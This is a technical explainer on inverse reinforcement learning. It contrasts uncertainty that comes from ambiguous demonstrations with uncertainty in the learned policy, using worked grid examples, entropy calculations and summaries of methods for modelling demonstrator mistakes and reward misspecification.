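# Two sources of uncertainty in inverse reinforcement learning: ambiguous demonstrations and ambiguous learned policies

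## From demonstrations to a policy, and where uncertainty enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses recordings of someone performing a task to infer the reward function they were trying to maximise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and the program searches for behaviour that maximises it.

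Most users of IRL ultimately want a policy, a rule for acting. IRL infers a reward from demonstrations and then derives a policy from that reward. Uncertainty about the right action can come from the demonstrations or from the learned policy. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) separated these two sources and used both to decide where a learning program should ask a human for help.

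### A robot on a grid

Most IRL methods describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot might have to travel from the top left cell of a rectangular grid to the bottom right one. Each cell is a state, and in each state the robot has four actions: RIGHT, DOWN, LEFT and UP. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. On the simplest grid, the robot always lands in the cell it aimed for, or stays where it is if the move would take it off the grid. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set their readers a version with random movement, in which a drone flies over a 20 by 20 grid with a storm over part of it. The nearer the drone is to the eye of the storm, the more likely the wind is to push it in a random direction. Both versions are "Markov" because the probabilities for the next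 state depend only on the present state and action, not on the route taken to get there.

The last two parts of the process are the reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, which is usually a little below 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

A policy gives, for each state, a probability for each action; a policy that always picks the same action in a given state is the special case where one probability is 1. To compare actions one needs their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward of taking that action and then acting by a given policy afterwards. If the robot acts as well as possible from the next step on, Q-values satisfy the equation

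Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states.

For example, suppose the step that enters the goal earns 10, every other step earns nothing, γ is 0.9, and the run ends at the goal. In the bottom-row cell two steps to the left of the goal, RIGHT brings the robot next to the goal, where the following step earns 10, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. DOWN runs into the edge and wastes a step, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. LEFT and UP each lead to a cell three steps from the goal, so both have a Q-value of 7.29. RIGHT is the best action, but a robot that made a mistake here would lose fairly little. A standard algorithm called value iteration finds these numbers for the whole grid by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

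### Demonstrations, reward, policy

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a demonstrator took in them. The literature calls the demonstrator "the expert", even when some of the expert's actions are plainly wrong. Most methods assume that the learner knows the transition function, so on the grid it knows where each move leads and lacks only the reward function.

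Next, the program finds the reward, usually by repeated trial. It starts with a provisional reward, solves the MDP to find the behaviour that reward would produce, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and tries again. Many methods keep the search manageable by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a), so that the program only has to find the weights. For a driver, the features might include speed and distance to other cars.

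Methods differ in their criteria for how well a reward explains the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's early algorithm, as Arora and Doshi describe it, uses a linear program to find a reward that maximizes the margin between the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over all states, while favoring small rewards over large ones. Odom and Natarajan build on this family of methods. Each demonstrated action adds the constraint that, under the inferred reward, the action must be worth at least as much as every alternative in that state. They point out that this formulation needs a correct constraint for every state. A demonstrator who makes mistakes supplies incorrect constraints, and a state that good routes rarely pass through may have no reliable constraint.

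Once a reward has been learned, the remaining step is ordinary reinforcement learning or planning. Odom and Natarajan run value iteration on the learned reward and turn the resulting Q-values into a policy.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying actions

Behaviour cloning is a shorter way from demonstrations to a policy. It fits the policy directly, using the recorded states as inputs and the recorded actions as labels. It is simple and often works well, but it is prone to drift. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has less training data to rely on and errs again, until the robot reaches states that no demonstration covered.

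Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. An IRL method could instead learn that the expert's routes tend to use roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then plan new routes with the same properties.

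The reward also transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi, following an argument by Stuart Russell, note that even a slight change in the noise of the transition function can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies and requires only replanning. The same is true when a robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

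Writing a reward by hand, instead of learning it from demonstrations, is difficult because many tasks involve several aims at once. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as a case where it is hard to say exactly how the aims should trade off. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer could give +1 for actions that bring the merging car's speed closer to that of the car beside it and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This reward covers speed but not the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition requires more tuning.

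Despite these advantages, IRL links the policy to the demonstrations less directly than behaviour cloning does. In behaviour cloning, the policy's action in a state comes fairly directly from what the demonstrator did there or in similar states. IRL first infers a reward function from evidence all over the grid, then computes the policy from that reward. How decisive the policy is in a state may therefore not match how much evidence there is in that state. Arora and Doshi mention one symptom of this indirect link, that a policy computed from a learned reward may fail to reproduce the demonstrations the reward came from.

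### Entropy and the Boltzmann policy

Both kinds of doubt concern a set of probabilities over actions, and the usual measure of how spread out such a set is goes by the name of entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one action is certain. With four actions it reaches its maximum, ln 4 = 1.386, when all four are equally likely.

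Suppose a robot goes RIGHT with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.1. The 0.7 contributes 0.250 to the entropy and each 0.1 contributes 0.230, for a total of 0.940. If the robot instead goes RIGHT or DOWN with probability 0.5 each, each of those actions contributes 0.347, for a total of 0.693. The entropy is lower in the second case, even though the robot has a clear preference only in the first. This happens because entropy measures the spread over all the actions, including the unlikely ones, rather than the gap between the best action and the runner-up.

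To speak of the entropy of a policy one needs action probabilities, and Q-values are not probabilities. The Boltzmann policy makes the conversion by choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

p(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. For the bottom-row cell above, with Q-values of 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 7.29, this gives 0.57 for RIGHT, 0.23 for DOWN, and 0.10 each for LEFT and UP. One may multiply the Q-values by a constant first. A constant of 0.1 flattens the probabilities to 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.23, while a large constant puts nearly everything on RIGHT. The order of the actions stays the same throughout.

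This formula has two separate uses in IRL, which are easy to confuse. One is to describe an imperfect demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of IRL, which Arora and Doshi summarise, assumes that the demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is calculated from the candidate reward being tested. Dividing by β is the same as multiplying by the constant 1/β, so a larger β means a more erratic demonstrator. (The survey's explanation reverses this.) Under this assumption, the demonstrator can make mistakes, but worse mistakes are less likely. A single DOWN in the bottom row therefore counts somewhat against the reward that places the goal at the bottom right, but does not rule it out. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions and combining the product with a prior belief gives the reward posterior, which is a probability distribution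 over reward functions given the demonstrations.

The Boltzmann formula's other use comes at the end of the process, when the learner has Q-values from its inferred reward and needs a policy. Here the formula is a design choice, not a model of anyone's behaviour. One alternative is a greedy policy, which would put probability 1 on the best action. Its entropy would be zero in every state with a single best action, however small that action's advantage over the next best. Odom and Natarajan use the Boltzmann policy only for this conversion. Their reward comes from the linear program, which contains no Boltzmann model of the demonstrator.

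### The two sources, and why a learner needs both

Odom and Natarajan identify two sources of uncertainty in IRL, one in its input and one in its output. The demonstrations can be ambiguous about the correct action in some states, either because too few of them cover those states or because the demonstrator made mistakes. The final policy may also not make clear which action the agent should take.

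Their running example is a grid like the one above, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The demonstrator's most frequent action is correct in most cells but wrong in the three middle cells of the bottom row, even though the correct action there is just to keep going RIGHT. The aim is to find those cells early and have an expert correct them.

The learner needs a measure of uncertainty because the expert's time is limited. With unlimited access, it could ask about every cell. Odom and Natarajan assume a fixed budget of queries, after which the learner must use the policy it has. The same problem arises in active learning, where programs choose which examples a person should label. A common solution is to ask where the current prediction is least certain. Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar scheme for behaviour cloning, in which the robot requests another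 demonstration whenever its confidence in a state drops below a threshold.

Applying that answer to IRL means choosing between uncertainty in the demonstrations and uncertainty in the learned policy. A learner that uses only the demonstrations will tend to query cells that nobody visited, including some in the right-hand column. But if the demonstrations elsewhere have already produced a reward that favors the bottom right corner, the policy in that column chooses DOWN with little uncertainty, and the query is probably wasted. Odom and Natarajan also observe that the uncertainty in the demonstrations stays constant as advice comes in, whereas each new piece of advice can change the reward and therefore the policy. A learner that used only the demonstrations couldn't tell when advice about one cell had resolved the uncertainty in another.

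Looking only at the policy, conversely, can miss uncertainty that is visible in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator went UP about as often as RIGHT in one of the bottom-row cells. The program still has to infer a reward, and that reward may favour UP by a wide margin. The policy is then confident and wrong, and only the mixed actions recorded in that cell show that there is a problem. The policy adds information in cells where the demonstrations look consistent. The demonstrator may have gone RIGHT every time, yet the Q-values for RIGHT and DOWN are equal, perhaps because both actions begin equally short routes or because mistaken demonstrations elsewhere have distorted the reward.

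Odom and Natarajan measure uncertainty in the demonstrations, from which IRL infers a reward, and in the policy learned from that reward. A weighted sum of the two gives each state a single score. They don't measure uncertainty about the reward itself because many different rewards can lead to the same policy, so a learner may be quite unsure of the reward and still know what to do.

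## Uncertainty from the demonstrations: too few examples and wrong ones

To measure how much doubt the demonstrations leave, Odom and Natarajan work one state at a time. For each state s, the learner counts how often the demonstrator took each action there, turns the counts into frequencies P_s(a), and computes their entropy:

F(s) = −Σ P_s(a) ln P_s(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a. F(s) is the demonstration uncertainty of the state. A state that the demonstrator never entered has no frequencies at all, and for this case they suggest Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one to the count of every action. On the grid, with its four actions, suppose a state has N recorded actions, of which n_a were action a. Then

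P_s(a) = (n_a + 1) / (N + 4).

An unvisited state gets a probability of 1/4 for each action, and the frequencies in every visited state move some way towards 1/4.

### Four states on the grid

Four invented states show how F behaves.

| State | Recorded actions | Smoothed frequencies (RIGHT, DOWN, LEFT, UP) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.386 |
| B | RIGHT ten times, correctly | 11/14, 1/14, 1/14, 1/14 | 0.755 |
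| C | RIGHT five times, DOWN five times | 6/14, 6/14, 1/14, 1/14 | 1.103 |
| D | DOWN ten times, where RIGHT is correct | 1/14, 11/14, 1/14, 1/14 | 0.755 |

In state B, each of the four terms contributes a little under 0.19, for a total of 0.755. Without smoothing, the total would be zero, because all ten recorded actions are identical. Smoothing mixes the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution, whose weight is 4/(N + 4). This weight is 1 when there are no recordings, 0.29 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred, so F approaches the entropy of the demonstrator's actual habits as recordings accumulate. After a hundred recordings of only RIGHT, F is 0.162. After fifty RIGHTs and fifty DOWNs, it is 0.788, and it would approach ln 2 = 0.693 with more data split the same way.

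So any further data reduces the effect of scarcity, but a true half-and-half split remains. A single new recording can still raise F if it disagrees with the earlier ones. For example, one DOWN after the ten RIGHTs in state B raises F from 0.755 to 0.857.

Scarcity and disagreement both raise F, so the learner cannot tell from its value which of them is present. For example, one state might have three recorded actions, all RIGHT, and another might have ten, of which seven are RIGHT and one goes in each other direction. After smoothing, both states have a probability of 4/7 for RIGHT and 1/7 for each of the other actions, so F is 1.154 in both. But the learner has hardly any data on the first state, while in the second the demonstrator departed from RIGHT three times in ten.

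State D has the same F as state B because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which action each one belongs to. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, F is as low as it would be for correct behaviour, and more recordings of that mistake lower it further. A learner that chose its queries by F alone would ask about A, then about C, and would have no reason to ask about D before B.

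Odom and Natarajan describe F in two ways that do not quite agree. Their Definition 3 calls it the uncertainty with respect to the number of demonstrations provided for the state, while their algorithm computes an entropy. A measure based only on the number would give B, C and D the same score, since each has ten recordings. An entropy without smoothing would not depend on the number, so a state with one RIGHT and a state with ten would both score zero. The smoothed entropy is between these two measures, and its exact position depends on the constant added to each count. Changing that constant from 1 to 0.1 lowers F to 0.162 in state B and 0.788 in state C, but leaves it at 1.386 in state A. The two descriptions come closest to agreeing when the recorded actions in a state are consistent, but neither singles out state D.

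### More data, or a different kind of information

State A needs more examples. Any competent demonstration that passes through it will help, even if the learner has no information about the demonstrator's failings. Later work has developed tests for how many examples are enough. It is less clear what State C needs, because the demonstrator may be making mistakes half the time, or RIGHT and DOWN may begin equally short routes, in which case there is nothing to correct.

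The remedy for mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random mistake is a slip, such as occasionally pressing the wrong key. If slips are rare and fall on different actions, the correct action becomes the most frequent one as data accumulate, so more examples help here too. A systematic mistake recurs whenever the demonstrator is in the same kind of state, so more examples from the same demonstrator would only repeat it. Odom and Natarajan give the example of a driver who rolls through a stop sign at one intersection and is therefore likely to roll through most of them. They assume that experts err in this way, and they built such mistakes into their grid experiments.

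The simplest models of error cover only slips. For instance, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Bayesian IRL's Boltzmann model of the demonstrator, which multiplies the Q-values by the same constant c in every state and treats each recorded action as a separate draw.

This causes a problem in state D. Suppose c is 1 and, under the true reward, RIGHT is worth 1 more than DOWN there. One DOWN would then be about 2.7 times less probable than one RIGHT, but ten DOWNs would be e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable than ten RIGHTs. If the demonstrator chooses DOWN ten times because of one mistaken belief, the calculation treats that one mistake as ten independent pieces of evidence. The reward posterior then moves strongly towards rewards that make DOWN the right action.

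The recordings from state D don't show that DOWN is wrong, because they fit a demonstrator who wants to go DOWN just as well as one who wants to go RIGHT and is confused. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner cannot recover both a reward and a model of the demonstrator's behaviour from a single data set merely by preferring the simplest combination of the two (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). The learner needs information from elsewhere. It can ask an expert for a correction, as Odom and Natarajan's algorithm does, or use a model of error that draws on more than the action counts.

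### Modelling the mistakes

One such source is the identity of the demonstrators. If several people perform the task and the learner knows who did what, it can attribute to each person the habits that the others don't share. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called IRLEED on this principle. It gives each demonstrator i two parameters. The reward bias b_i is the difference between the true reward r and the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, r + b_i. The precision β_i says how consistently the demonstrator acts on that biased reward:

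probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β_i × Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i comes from r + b_i. (Here β multiplies the Q-values instead of dividing them.) A low precision describes random slips. A large bias with a high precision describes state D, where the demonstrator goes the wrong way reliably.

The learner estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together by looking for the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. It adjusts each bias until the model reproduces that demonstrator's average behaviour. It adjusts the shared reward to fit all demonstrators at once, giving more weight to those with high precision. If the model earns more of a demonstrator's apparent reward than the demonstrator did, the learner lowers its estimate of that demonstrator's precision.

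Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with maximum entropy IRL, a standard method for finding the most random policy whose average features match those of the demonstrations. They prove that when this method treats a mixed group of demonstrators as one expert, its policy earns no more reward than the group's average. In their grid experiment, they simulated five flawed demonstrators at each of 121 combinations of precision and bias, collected 40 runs from each demonstrator and repeated every combination 100 times. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased, so that their errors were systematic. In one example, the demonstrators visited the top left corner too often, which led maximum entropy IRL to assign that corner too much reward. IRLEED removed most of the excess.

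The researchers also tested IRLEED on Atari games, adding recordings of human players to runs by a trained program. The human recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing, so they matched the simulator poorly. With these recordings added, IRLEED's average score rose from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. The scores of IQ, the method IRLEED extends, changed little (754 to 755 and 8,092 to 8,182). All these scores are averages over only five training runs.

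IRLEED's weak point is that the data can't determine how much to attribute to the shared reward and how much to the biases. Adding some quantity to the reward and subtracting it from every bias leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore don't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward, and in practice they penalise large biases. In the grid simulations, they drew each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel. But people who learned a task from the same teacher might well share a bias.

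Ranking the demonstrations gives the learner a different kind of outside information. If someone ranks the runs that go RIGHT above the runs that go DOWN, the learner has a reason to treat DOWN as the mistake, however often it occurs. Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, combined rankings with an estimate of uncertainty in a method called Gaussian Ranking IRL. A neural network outputs a mean reward μ and a variance σ² for each state and action. The variance is meant to grow where the rankings are ambiguous, so that the learner does not exaggerate the difference in reward between runs that are nearly equal.

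The Gaussian Ranking IRL network was trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments and tested on simulated walking robots. The demonstrations came from programs saved at different stages of training, and runs from programs that earned more reward were ranked higher. Gaussian Ranking IRL ordered runs correctly slightly more often than T-REX, an earlier ranking method: 99.88% against 99.78% for the one-legged Hopper, 98.42% against 97.35% for Ant, and 98.67% against 98.42% for HalfCheetah. Policies trained on its mean reward also earned more than policies trained on T-REX's reward, although both methods performed poorly on HalfCheetah.

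However, the rankings cannot determine the variance separately from the mean. In the formula that Lin and Shin use for training, the score of a run is the sum of μ + σ²/2 over its steps, and the mean and variance appear nowhere else. Lowering μ by 0.5 and raising σ² by 1 in the same place therefore leaves every ranking probability unchanged. A high variance also raises a run's score instead of marking the run as more uncertain. Their plots for Hopper do show a higher variance where the runs of good and bad demonstrators overlap, but the training objective does not require this. They also leave the variance out when they train the policy, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The small gains in ranking accuracy are thus weak evidence that the method measures uncertainty.

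Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a probabilistic model of mistakes altogether. Their method requires, for each demonstrator k, a declared upper limit ε_k on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible for demonstrator k if, under that reward,

(best achievable return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ ε_k.

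The learner keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards can shrink but never grow.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set is guaranteed to shrink if the newcomer's limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the newcomer's (discounted) time spent on other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of the time on new ones, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004. This is less strict than it looks, because the method scales rewards to sum to one over all pairs, which makes every quantity small. The set may also shrink under looser limits. Kim and colleagues also prove that the learner can recover rewards under which the best policy is optimal even if no demonstrator comes close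 to that policy, provided that the demonstrators together visit enough of the state-action pairs.

Their main test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that let the robot jump to another cell. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. With all 20 demonstrators, only one knew the correct action at each portal entrance, so the recorded frequencies there would mostly favour the wrong action. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall barely changed with maximum entropy IRL, going from 0.564 to 0.550, but fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method. In the feasible-set method, the constraint from the one demonstrator who uses a portal holds however many others ignore it. In the easier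 version, where each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL and from 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible-set method.

A second test used a similar design with a small language model. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The learned model ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

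The method depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantees fail, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues concede that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how robust the results are.

IRLEED, Gaussian Ranking IRL and the feasible-set method all rely on differences between demonstrations. Suppose every demonstrator mistakenly goes DOWN in state D instead of RIGHT. IRLEED can then treat the shared habit as part of the true reward. No run goes RIGHT in that state, so a ranking can't place one higher. The feasible set still contains any reward under which going DOWN is optimal. Only a correction from someone who knows that RIGHT is better will help.

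### When the model of error is wrong

A model of error can itself be wrong, and this may badly mislead the learner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases by changing one part of the equation that defines Q-values. Short-sighted people, for example, used a lower discount factor, and people with an illusion of control planned as if the results of their actions were more predictable than they were. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so inferences about it can't be checked. They found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the learner worse off than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior belief.

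A learner that identified the type of bias correctly, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed noise. With the correct model, a biased demonstrator could even be more informative than a perfectly rational one. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference. In tests on small random decision problems, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that led to better inference than a rational demonstrator did.

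Skalse and Abate call a model of behaviour robust to a given error if the reward it leads to is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the assumption of an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann model is robust to several forms of it. Odom and Natarajan's linear program assumes optimality, although their version lets the solver violate a demonstrated constraint in exchange for a penalty. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what a person wants. They note that a wrong reward can be acceptable when the aim is only to imitate, provided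 the resulting behaviour is good.

A more optimistic result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first confirm the bad news. In tasks with continuous actions, they can always construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model and yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. But the construction works by altering the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data set, which is unlikely to occur by chance. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that

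expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/k) × average divergence,

where the divergence (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the demonstrator's real action probabilities are from the assumed ones in the states the demonstrator visits, and k is a constant from the smoothness condition. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

The condition roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, further rises never make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but their experiments still fit the bound, both on grids with simulated biases and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people who played the game tended to make a systematic mistake, misjudging gravity and crashing before they had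 moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that it measures error by the distance between parameters. Two rewards with similar parameters can still rank policies in opposite orders. The experiments do little to answer these objections, because the unknown reward in each was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. They do show that, in simple tasks, an ordinary human bias need not cause the disasters possible in the worst case.

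A learner may also be able to detect that its model is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate the demonstrator's precision β together with the reward, instead of fixing β in advance. If a person keeps pushing the arm closer to the table, and none of the robot's candidate rewards involves distance to the table, the person's behaviour looks almost random under all of them. The estimate of β is then low for every candidate, which suggests that the right one is missing. This sign is less reliable when the set of candidates is rich, because the learner can more easily find a wrong reward that fits and treat the remaining discrepancy as slight noise. On a grid where every cell can have its own reward, some reward will usually account for ten DOWNs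 in state D, and β will stay high.

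## Uncertainty in the learned policy: when no action stands out

Once the learner has settled on a reward, value iteration gives it a Q-value for every action in every state. These Q-values can leave a further kind of doubt, because they may not put any one action clearly ahead. To measure it, Odom and Natarajan convert the Q-values into Boltzmann probabilities p(s, a), proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and take their entropy:

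G(s) = −Σ_a p(s, a) ln p(s, a).

G(s) is the policy uncertainty of state s. It has the same entropy formula as the demonstration uncertainty F(s), but F uses frequencies the learner counted, while G uses probabilities it calculated from its one learned reward.

Suppose the learner ends up with these Q-values in the four states A to D:

| State | Q-values (RIGHT, DOWN, LEFT, UP) | Boltzmann probabilities | G |
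|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.529 |
| B | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.884 |
| C | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.838 |
| D | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.04, 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.529 |

In state A, the policy strongly favours RIGHT, yet G is well above zero. RIGHT contributes only 0.121 to G, and each of the three poor actions contributes 0.136. State D has the same G as state A, although the policy favours the wrong action in D.

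Only the differences between the Q-values within a state affect G. Adding 100 to all four values in state A multiplies every exponential by exp(100), which cancels out of the probabilities. A state where every action is excellent can therefore have the same G as one where every action is terrible.

### Ties, small gaps and weak rewards

In state B, G is high because RIGHT and DOWN are tied. The tie may be harmless. In the middle of the grid, both actions begin equally short routes to the bottom right corner, so the robot can take either. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a test grid with a more extreme case, a "jail" cell that the robot can never leave. If the reward depends only on the cell, all actions in jail are worth the same, so G takes its maximum value of 1.386 even though advice about what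 to do there would be useless.

State C has a best action, since RIGHT beats DOWN by 1. A greedy policy would always choose RIGHT in C, whereas in B it would have to break a tie. But G is only slightly lower in C than in B (0.838 versus 0.884), so a learner that uses only G can barely distinguish a small gap from a tie.

G can also be high because the reward is too weak to separate the actions. With Q-values of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, RIGHT is the only best action, but G is 1.385, almost the maximum. This can happen if the demonstrations gave the learner little reason to value one cell over another. It also happens when the reward is far away and discounting has shrunk it. In the earlier example, the bottom-row cell two steps from the goal has Q-values of 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 7.29, and G is 1.127. Ten steps from the goal on a longer row, the Q-values would be 3.87, 3.49, 3.14 and 3.14, and G would be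 1.337, even though RIGHT is just as clearly the correct action there.

The learner's Q-value for DOWN is 0.39 lower than for RIGHT in the distant cell, compared with 0.9 lower near the goal. So a high G tends to mark states where the choice of action matters little, provided the learned reward is right. G does not reflect the possibility that the learned reward is wrong, in which case the choice may matter a great deal.

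### The effect of the reward's scale

Whether a gap of 1 is small depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies all the Q-values by the same constant and leaves the best actions unchanged. It does change G:

| Q-values multiplied by | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.268 | 1.275 | 1.294 | 1.268 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.694 | 0.193 | 0.004 |

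When the Q-values are multiplied by a large number, G approaches the logarithm of the number of tied best actions, which is ln 2 = 0.693 in state B and zero in the other three states. With a small multiplier, it approaches ln 4 in every state. Rescaling can also reorder the states. B is more uncertain than C at the original scale, but less uncertain when the Q-values are divided by three. A learner that asked about the state with the highest G would ask a different question depending on the units of the Q-values.

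In Odom and Natarajan's method, these units depend on a limit the designer chooses, r_max, rather than on the demonstrations. Their linear program keeps each state's reward between −r_max and r_max. Until an expert gives advice, everything else in the program scales with the reward, so doubling r_max doubles the learned reward and all the Q-values. Odom and Natarajan report the program's two other settings for their experiments but no value for r_max.

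A Boltzmann model of the demonstrator would let the data determine the reward's scale, but only if the learner knew how consistent the demonstrator was. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that assuming the wrong constant in the Boltzmann formula has the same effect as rescaling the reward. If the demonstrator's true constant is 3 and the learner assumes 1, the learner accounts for the extra consistency by inferring a reward three times as large. The learner still ranks the actions correctly, but G in state C would fall from 0.838 to 0.193.

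### Many rewards, one policy

Odom and Natarajan do not measure uncertainty about the reward itself because different rewards can produce the same policy. They cite Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) for this point.

A reward that is zero everywhere is the simplest example of a reward that fits too many policies. As The Gradient points out, every policy is optimal under it, so it is always a possible solution to the IRL problem. Ng and Russell avoid such uninformative solutions by preferring rewards with a large margin between the best action and the next best.

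Potential shaping produces a less trivial family. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding these rewards never changes the optimal policies. For example, give the cell just left of the goal a potential of 5 and every other cell zero, with γ at 0.9. Entering that cell now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from there to the goal earns 10 − 5 = 5. From one cell further left, going RIGHT is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. In the cell next to the goal, every Q-value falls by 5, so the differences between the actions stay the same.

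In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), so it leaves the Boltzmann policy and G unchanged, however much it changes the reward. Rescaling the reward also preserves the optimal policy, but it changes G. G is therefore unaffected by one large source of ambiguity in the reward and sensitive to another.

In a corridor cell where the robot can only go forward, the policy is certain under any reward, and G is zero. The reward cannot affect what the robot should do in the jail cell either, but G is 1.386 there because the robot has four actions that all have the same result.

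Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two aims. Someone who uses IRL to understand the motives of mice in a maze wants to know the reward itself. Someone who wants a good policy can stop collecting information about a pair of actions once it is clear which is better, even if it is unclear by how much. Odom and Natarajan want a good policy.

### A confident policy from an arbitrary choice

The ambiguity of the reward becomes a problem when the rewards that fit the demonstrations disagree about what to do. G cannot register the disagreement, because the learner computes it from only one of them. (Measures that use the whole reward posterior can.)

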